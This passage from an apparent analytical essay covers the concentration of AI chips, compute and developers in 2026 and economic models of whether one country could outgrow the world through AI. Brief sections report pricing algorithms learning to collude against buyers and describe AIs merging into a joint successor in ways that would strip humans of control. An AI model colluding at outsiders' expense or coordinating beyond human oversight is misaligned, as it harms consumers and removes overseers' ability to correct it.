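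*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, also by Dai, describes this as combining utility functions, which are numerical scores for how good each outcome is. Suppose one AI wants forests and another wants factories. They might agree on a successor that weights forests at 60% and factories at 40%. They could build it somewhere both can watch, hand over their resources in small steps, and then shut themselves down. After that, neither could break the agreement, because neither would exist as a separate agent.

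Current AI models cannot merge in this sense, and it is unclear whether they have goals stable enough to combine. Even if they could merge, the two sides would have to bargain over how much weight each side's goals receive. An AI that people can correct or switch off would also be hard to merge with one that nobody controls, because those people would either gain control over the merged AI or lose the control they had.

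Better verification could encourage rivals either to stay separate or to merge. If they can trust each other's promises, they have less need to merge, because a treaty gives them many of the same benefits. But verification also makes a merger less risky, since each side can check that the merged successor will honour its share of the bargain. Rivals who value independence for its own sake have a reason to choose the treaty that AIs who care only about outcomes may lack.

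### When cooperation becomes a singleton or a cartel

Suppose five powers let a shared AI system close any biological laboratory that breaks agreed rules, but keep control of everything else. They would still be separate centres. If the system could also direct all five armies and budgets, and no member could leave or change the system's goals, the five would in effect be a singleton, even if they kept their parliaments.

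If members can easily leave, their commitment is weak, and each may worry that the others are preparing to go. Banning exit would strengthen the commitment but might make mistakes permanent. Limiting it to a few dangerous activities would reduce the harm from such mistakes.

Collusion is cooperation at the expense of outsiders, and firms can do it without merging. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned, over repeated games, to keep prices above the competitive level. Real-world evidence also comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms don't try enough alternatives to discover that undercutting a rival would be profitable. Hadfield and Koh add that a company selling agents to many competitors could enable collusion by supplying agents that are good at keeping prices high together.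 A market could then have hundreds of legally separate firms that set prices almost as if they had one owner.

Competitors can agree to hold back without colluding. The fishers of Alanya agreed to take turns at the best fishing spots to stop fighting over them, not to make buyers pay more. An agreement among AI developers to delay dangerous systems could protect the public, or it could mainly keep out newcomers. Outsiders would have more reason to trust it if they could inspect the evidence of danger and new developers could join on the same terms.

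Competition authorities can break up a cartel of firms because they have power over its members. A cartel of the leading states would have no such authority above it. Smaller states could resist only if they had something the cartel needed or could persuade one of its members to leave. Otherwise, they would live under something close to a singleton, even if the cartel's members still disagreed.

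## How concentrated is advanced AI in late 2026?

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, the large data centres that hold them, and the models that developers train there. In late 2026, very few companies design or make the chips. More companies own them, and several developers have models of similar ability. Concentration matters because a cartel is easier to organise among three members than among thirty, and one company can dominate more easily if it already controls something the others need.

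### Counting effective competitors

The effective number that Taagepera calculated for states also applies to firms. It is one divided by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if the index is above 0.18, which corresponds to fewer than about 5.6 equal firms.

Some of the best data are on computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

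| Developer | Computing power used (thousands of H100s) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squares add up to 0.222, so the effective number is 4.5. The maximum for five firms is 5, so these developers are fairly close to equal. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, but even if its use were at the top of Epoch AI's range, the effective number would be 4.1. The calculation leaves out Chinese developers and everyone else, so it measures only how equal these five are.

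### Chips and their owners

Chip design is much more concentrated. Nvidia had about 70% of the market for AI chips in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). With a share that large, the effective number of designers is at most about two, however many rivals divide the rest. Nvidia's share may fall, because Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now design chips for their own workloads. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

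Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these custom chips, and it makes Nvidia's too. A new design therefore gives customers an alternative to Nvidia but usually not to TSMC.

Most of the finished chips go to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%. If the other four had equal shares, and a great many small owners held the remaining 29%, the effective number of owners would be 8.7. Real shares are less even, so the true number is lower.

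Counting by country gives a very different result, because American companies owned at least 71% of the computing power, which puts the effective number of countries below two. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time. These figures are based on the owner's nationality and leave out smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but doubts it could close much of the gap. Since the US tightened its export controls, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

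The largest AI data centres are also concentrated. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that China had three of the world's 60 largest in July 2026. *Between Concentration and Decentralization* (Lau, 2026) cites 2025 research which found that only 33 countries hosted any public cloud for AI, and only 24 had the kind of capacity needed to train the most advanced models.

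No company has kept the largest data centre for long. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites built for SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the record holders.

### Developers that rent from their rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies computing power to a company whose models compete with its own. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

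The large technology companies have also bought shares in the AI companies that rent computing power from them. According to Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), these stakes were growing quickly in early 2026, but none gave control.

An effective number of 4.5 may therefore overstate how independent the developers are. Anthropic counts as a separate firm in the table, but it would be in serious trouble if Amazon and Google both refused to renew its contracts. It is less exposed than a developer with one supplier because it can make several suppliers compete for its business, and any supplier that refused would lose a very large customer. Its position is closer to that of Lakewood, with its choice of providers, than to that of offices under a party boss, but this would change if the suppliers acted together.

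### How far behind are the followers?

The top-ranked AI models change often. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

Meta was further back. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's newest model at 65 on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026). *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and the smaller Muse Ember 36, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. These scores can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl index, because a score of 65 doesn't mean a model is 48% more capable than one that scores 44. A cheap model with a lower score may also be the better choice for routine work.

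A gap measured in time is easier to interpret than one measured in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight model to the day anyone could first download the open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days (2.3 months) |
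| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 days (3.1 months) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 days (2.1 months) |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days (5.7 months) |

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind, and Ergo was about six. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Kimi led every other open-weight model on Raschka's measure, so Mistral must have been at least three months behind.

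Other estimates of the lag are similar, though they vary somewhat by task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones on average. It found in September that closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models held the next four. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it used other organisations' data for these findings. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. That figure matters more to anyone worried about attack and defence.

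All these comparisons use public models. Developers can use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so open models are at least as far behind the best existing model as the published lag, and possibly much further. Followers may also have unreleased models, so the real gap between two developers is harder to know. But people who rely on downloads can't use the followers' unreleased models either.

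### Who earns the money?

Revenue is more concentrated than model quality. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates Anthropic's at above $65 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earned about a tenth as much as those two combined. The effective number of firms among these eight is about 2.3. Google and Meta are excluded because much of their AI revenue comes through search and advertising, and outsiders cannot separate it cleanly.

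OpenAI had around a billion users, yet Anthropic earned more revenue. User counts are also a poor measure of market share, since one person can use several assistants in a day.

Open models are cheap, so revenue probably understates how much people use them. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day in August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. The market was growing fast between those dates, so Fireworks may never have been ahead of OpenAI's service at the same time, but open models were clearly being heavily used. By contrast, Cloutier and colleagues say, the open model DeepSeek-R1 attracted great attention in early 2025 but did almost no economically valuable work.

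### What keeps the leaders ahead

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from press reports. Running the models took 60% of revenue, so at that rate Anthropic would have needed more than $10 billion in sales to pay for the training as well. A developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales.

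The number of developers a market can support depends on whether training budgets grow faster than sales. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised sales of about $105 billion. If 40% of that were left after running costs, it would pay for ten training programmes the size of Anthropic's in 2025. But Anthropic's total spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If its training budget grew at that rate for a year, the same money would pay for only two or three programmes of the new size.

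Chips are also scarce. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a model in which the supply of tokens was growing three- or fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Developers with large revenues can reserve chips in advance and outbid newcomers. The added computing power may bring in more revenue, though such leads may or may not keep growing. A shortage can also help smaller rivals, because a leader that runs out of capacity has to turn customers away.

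### How followers catch up

Matching an older frontier model gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given capability to about a sixth each year. The computation used to train the largest language models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year, so followers can stay close to the leaders without catching up.

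Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts even more weight on algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in around three months. That many H100s would provide under 3% of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and many companies and governments could afford them.

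A developer that can afford the final training run also needs to know what to run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. A follower that learns the results can skip most of those experiments, while one that has to find them itself needs something closer to the leader's resources. The resources a follower needs therefore depend heavily on how research results spread.

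One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model picks up abilities that its developer did not have to discover, but this works only while the developer can query the stronger model. If a leader limited access or kept its best model private, followers that had depended on distillation would fall further behind. The short lags in Raschka's table may therefore partly reflect the leaders' decisions to sell access to their models.

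Knowledge also spreads when employees leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was earning more than OpenAI. An engineer who changes jobs can tell a new employer which approaches failed, even without taking any code. Secrecy agreements slow this spread but can't fully prevent it.

Distributed training would help followers in a different way, by letting them combine chips in several places. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every small step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind split training across eight groups of chips, which each ran hundreds of steps separately before merging their results. This matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, although the models were small.

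With such methods, a developer doesn't need one giant site, but it still needs chips. Owners other than the five hyperscalers held 29% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, slightly more than Google did. A coalition that pooled a tenth of that share would have had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, as much as SpaceXAI used. It would be harder to persuade hundreds of owners to give up other uses of their chips and agree on what to train. Hyperscalers can also use these methods to link their own sites, so distributed training doesn't automatically favour small owners.

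### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, such as a city's water pipes. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. Operating systems keep their users because everyone else's software runs on them. Naam argues that language models lack this advantage, so switching between them can stay almost effortless. In Naam's view, competition among several closed developers already reduces the risk of monopoly, and open-weight models reduce it further.

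Others look at the inputs and see a small group of owners. Siegler complains that a few technology giants increasingly own the AI companies too. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that analysts worry concentration among so few could dictate the pace of AI's development. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that even OpenAI's chief executive worries about control by a handful of companies. Altman runs one of those companies and was also arguing against trading liberty for safety, so his warning is partly a move in a dispute with competitors.

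Naam's reading fits the current market for AI models. Three companies are close together at the top, open models follow within months, and customers who don't need the very best model have many sellers to choose from. Fixed training costs push towards fewer developers, but so far sales have grown fast enough to support several. His case is weaker for customers who need the most capable models, and it could fail if the leaders stopped releasing their best ones.

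The other reading fits chip design, especially chip manufacturing, and computing power counted by country. It fits less well when computing power is counted by company, because several large companies own it and compete for customers, although their combined share has been rising. A developer unhappy with Amazon can move to Google, but TSMC probably made the chips in both companies' data centres.

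A polycentric order also needs centres that can act under shared rules, so having many models is not enough. Lau points out that once people can download and alter a model, there may be no clear owner to hold responsible when it causes harm. Naam prefers many AIs, but would reconsider if a model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction.

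## Can an early lead in AI grow into lasting dominance?

As of late 2026, the leading AI developers are only months apart, partly because those behind have copied those ahead. A small lead could still become permanent if being ahead made the leader grow faster than everyone else. A country might then dominate the world through ordinary economic growth rather than conquest.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

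In recent history, economies have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. American output is about eight times British output, and after a century of equal growth it would still be eight times as large.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how AGI and capable robots could let a country quickly turn extra output into extra labour, which it can't do today. The country would do this by building more chips and machines. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, so the growth rate could keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

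He illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Under this formula a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. With k = 0.1 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the results are:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
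|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 51 |

The follower almost doubles its output in under five years, which would be exceptionally fast growth today, yet it ends up with about 2% of the combined output.

The formula gives the leader infinite output at year 5, so no real economy could follow it for long. The leader would end up with nearly all of world output only if growth sped up until output doubled every couple of years, and physical limits did not stop the acceleration before then. Davidson finds this plausible because AI labour and physical infrastructure might eventually double within weeks.

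### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Countries trade, so a whole trading bloc may grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, then under the formula the other three-quarters would grow faster and the United States would fall behind. A country or bloc can be sure of outgrowing the others, even when they work together, only if it starts with more than half of world output.

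A bare majority gives a bloc little advantage unless growth continues for a long time. By the same formula, a bloc that starts with 60% of world output has 86% after growing tenfold and 98% after growing a hundredfold. One that starts with 51% has only 58% after growing tenfold and 84% after growing a hundredfold. If the 51% bloc reached physical limits early, its rivals would still have a large share.

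Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring it to about 73%. China might reach half if superintelligence required a massive industrial effort. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

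But no country can make everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, because every country's output would fall by the same proportion. If the leader's output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

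If trade between the leader and other countries stopped, the leader would probably lose a larger share of its output, because the others could still trade with one another. For example, if the leader's output fell from 60 units to 20 while the others' combined output fell from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer have a majority. Other countries are also protected while the leader needs what they supply, just as farmers at the tail of a Nepalese canal had a say while those at the head needed their labour. The Netherlands and Taiwan have similar protection until the leader can do without Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

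### Copying, and the fear of being next

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. More recently, DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with extra computation. Rivals can also hire spies, break into computers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

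Trade would spread the technology too. American AI might supply the thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. For example, American companies would compete to advise German factories, and German workers would use that advice to build new kinds of robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might also keep most of the gains.

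To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making its own country poorer to raise its share of world output. American companies would lose revenue, and many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies. Davidson sees two ways such a ban might happen anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and block the sales. Or the United States and its allies could agree to keep the technology from authoritarian rivals, as they already do to some extent with AI chips.

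Members of such an alliance might worry that some of them would be outgrown next. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join in the first place. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could keep the winners together, that AI might help them make binding commitments, or that they might take the risk anyway. If the winner were a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

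A polycentric order might survive inside the winning bloc if its members relied on commitments that none could cancel alone, but it would not if one government held the bloc together by force. In both cases, countries outside the bloc would have little economic weight.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to keep its AI technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends its current export controls.

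### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have an enormous advantage. Davidson thinks that capturing resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of technology, others will catch up. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it will keep its advantage after the technology gap closes.

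That argument does not require the leader to claim a larger share of space resources than its share of world output. If the race for space were winner-takes-all, a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources, so space could create dominance as well as preserve it. Davidson leaves open whether the race would be winner-takes-all. Other countries could foresee the result and would have good reason to resist, though the leader might persuade them not to by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

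A lead in collecting solar energy in space threatens the recovery of a polycentric order more than a technological lead does, because followers can copy an invention but can't use sunlight that someone else already collects.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, before a rival caught up. Suppose it has $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, and nine months to use them. It would end up with $512 trillion if the machines doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if they doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, provided AI had first greatly improved its own software. The company would also have to keep its government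 from intervening throughout.

### RAND's two-bloc model

Davidson's formula assumes that larger economies grow faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how a decisive economic advantage could arise. This is a lead that widens through economic feedback until the rival can no longer restore the balance. The term describes an economic position and does not imply that its holder can or will coerce anyone.

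The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and three gaps between them:

- Technology: how much better the leader's AI is.
- Deployment: how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- Hardware: how much more computing infrastructure the leader has.

Better technology encourages deployment, which provides data and experience that improve the technology. Better technology and more deployment both raise the leader's income, which pays for hardware that allows more deployment. The follower narrows the gaps by imitating the leader and investing.

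When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe the technology gap Δx and the deployment gap Δz:

- yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz
- yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

Here β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years.

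If λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows when βρ is greater than λxλz. If the deployment gap is held at 1, it adds β to the technology gap each year while imitation removes a fixed fraction, |λx|, of that gap, so the technology gap settles at β/|λx|. A technology gap of that size adds βρ/|λx| to the deployment gap each year, while the deployment gap loses |λz|. The deployment gap therefore grows if βρ/|λx| is greater than |λz|, or equivalently if βρ is greater than λxλz. Sytsma gives one example in which the lead grows and one in which it does not.

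| | "Scaling wall" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|
| β (use improves technology) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (technology increases use) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Result | Gaps close | Gaps widen |

In the flywheel example, the lead grows even though followers imitate fairly quickly, AI is only about as productive as a human worker, and a better model does not directly help to build the next one. It grows because use and quality strongly reinforce each other.

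A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but may not stop it, because the leader can use its higher income to buy more hardware than the follower can. With the flywheel's numbers, the gaps double about once a year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce.

The model measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader with twice the follower's income would later have 4 times as much, then 16 times, then 256 times. Sytsma notes that if imitation grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

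If λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself, because better AI helps build even better AI. The two blocs in this model then always diverge, however weak the other feedback loops are.

### What happened in the simulations

Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months, and investment responded quickly in some runs and slowly in others to differences in productivity.

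| Head start | Converged (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged. To open a hundredfold income gap in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

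In the remaining 16% to 38% of runs, the blocs were diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap. The leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's at year 20. A lead can therefore count as a decisive economic advantage in this model and still look like ordinary inequality for two decades.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, which took about ten years on average, 96% had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. Of the 82 that did not, 80 reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it through the flywheel alone, partly because growing deployment usually ran into hardware shortages.

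Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader had five times the follower's income. One response, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and vendor restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented.

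| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | Under 1% | 10% |
| | Medium | Under 1% | 15% |
| | Strong | Under 1% | 19% |

Denial fails against self-reinforcing technology mostly because it weakens the self-reinforcement too little to end it. Medium-strength denial lowers λx, the measure of self-reinforcement, by only 0.04, while positive values in the simulation went up to 0.50. It delayed the hundredfold gap by about a year. Earlier denial worked better, and strong denial that began soon after the leader pulled ahead prevented about a quarter of these gaps.

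The high success rates without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs. They also assume that the follower can impose such controls. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips only if it controlled a part of the supply chain that the leader could not replace.

### How the ranges shape the results

These shares depend heavily on the ranges from which the values came. The range for λx was −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of draws were positive, and every positive draw leads to divergence. The shares are not forecasts, and Sytsma does not present them that way.

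That means technology was self-reinforcing in roughly 2,500 runs, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts the other ranges but gives λx only a 10% chance of being positive would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, compared with 51% in the simulations.

The top of the range is also open to question. Sytsma assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, that its software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for the quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after imitation. These assumptions give 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. But this is the rate at which the technology gap would widen, whereas λx measures how much faster the gap widens for each unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology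 is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A one-off speed-up in research would widen the gap at a steady rate, which is bad for the follower but much milder than a gap that widens faster as it grows.

The flywheel's values are even less certain. Sytsma let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because AGI has no precedent from which to estimate them. Random draws from those ranges give an average βρ of 0.25, while λxλz can't exceed 0.11 when both terms are negative. The ranges therefore favour divergence even without self-reinforcing technology, at least while hardware is plentiful.

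Sytsma's model has only two blocs, so it leaves out coalitions, which is its most important omission for a question about polycentric order. Suppose the leader has 40% of world output and three followers have 20% each. By Davidson's formula, the leader outgrows any follower that stands alone but grows more slowly than all three together if they trade as one bloc. Sytsma's model also leaves out trade between the blocs and the possibility that a follower attacks before the gap becomes too wide. It assumes that AI can replace any human worker and stays under its operators' control.

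### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The sign of λx matters more than anything else in the model, so evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development is especially valuable. AI developers have most of that evidence, and their accounts differ.

According to the news site TokenFeed, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that code output had risen eightfold, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. In an internal survey, 130 employees estimated a fourfold gain, and the company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also tested the research judgment of its model Claude by asking it to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%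 of its own code*.

By August, Anthropic was saying that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported as its main finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It added that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

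The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Suppose AI makes half of a research project four times as fast and does nothing for the other half, perhaps because researchers are waiting for chips to finish an experiment. The whole project then goes only 1.6 times as fast. One company could call that significant, while another with slightly less automation or longer waits might see little change. Neither can observe how fast its research would have gone without AI, so both figures are partly guesses. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was also arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. That gave it a reason to emphasise acceleration, but it played down its own most striking number, which makes the rest more credible.

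Full automation of AI research still seems some way off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. But developers are handing more of the work to AI. In November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents control part of the company's computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The company has not disclosed how much computing power they control, and Kavukcuoglu said full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

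AI that speeds up research widens the leader's advantage only if it helps the leader more than the followers. If every developer's models double the speed of its research, their relative positions stay the same. For now, a follower can probably get most of the same speedup from its own model or by paying to use a rival's. The leader would gain much more if it kept a far better model private, or if AI systems became much more useful for research once they passed some level of ability.

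Google's recent progress suggests that AI developers who had fallen behind could still catch up in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 on its capability index, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous full-size model had scored 30, and its best smaller model 41. Google caught up with OpenAI, by its own account, without significantly accelerating its research. But Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and a smaller developer might not have caught up.

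### How fast can followers copy?

Estimates of how quickly a follower can catch up vary greatly depending on what it has to copy. Sytsma starts from a standard assumption in economics that technological knowledge loses 15% of its value a year, which would halve a technology gap in about four and a half years. The guide for deployment is the smartphone, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users. A chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre takes from just over one year to five and a half.

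AI models spread much faster than any of these, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the public leaders. A follower could therefore have nearly the same software as the leader and still be years behind in chips and data centres. In Sytsma's model, such a gap can grow through reinvestment in hardware, but the follower has a much better chance of stopping it.

A lag of a few months would matter more if progress sped up. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make computation six times as effective each year. At that rate, a follower whose algorithms are three months old needs about 1.6 times as much computation as the leader to get the same results. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and the follower was still three months behind, it would need about 88 times as much. To keep the gap at 1.6 times, it would have to copy the leader's algorithms ten times as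 fast too.

AI may help countries that are behind catch up by reproducing the leader's published research. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing known results is easier than finding new ones, so this ability could benefit followers more than the leader. However, it depends on the leader publishing its work, and a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

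## Can rivals keep one another in check?

A lead in AI might grow for years before it becomes overwhelming, which would give other countries time to respond. They could combine against the leader, sabotage its work, or go to war while they still have a chance of winning. Many scholars of international relations have thought that such responses normally stop any one state from dominating the rest.

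### Balance-of-power theory

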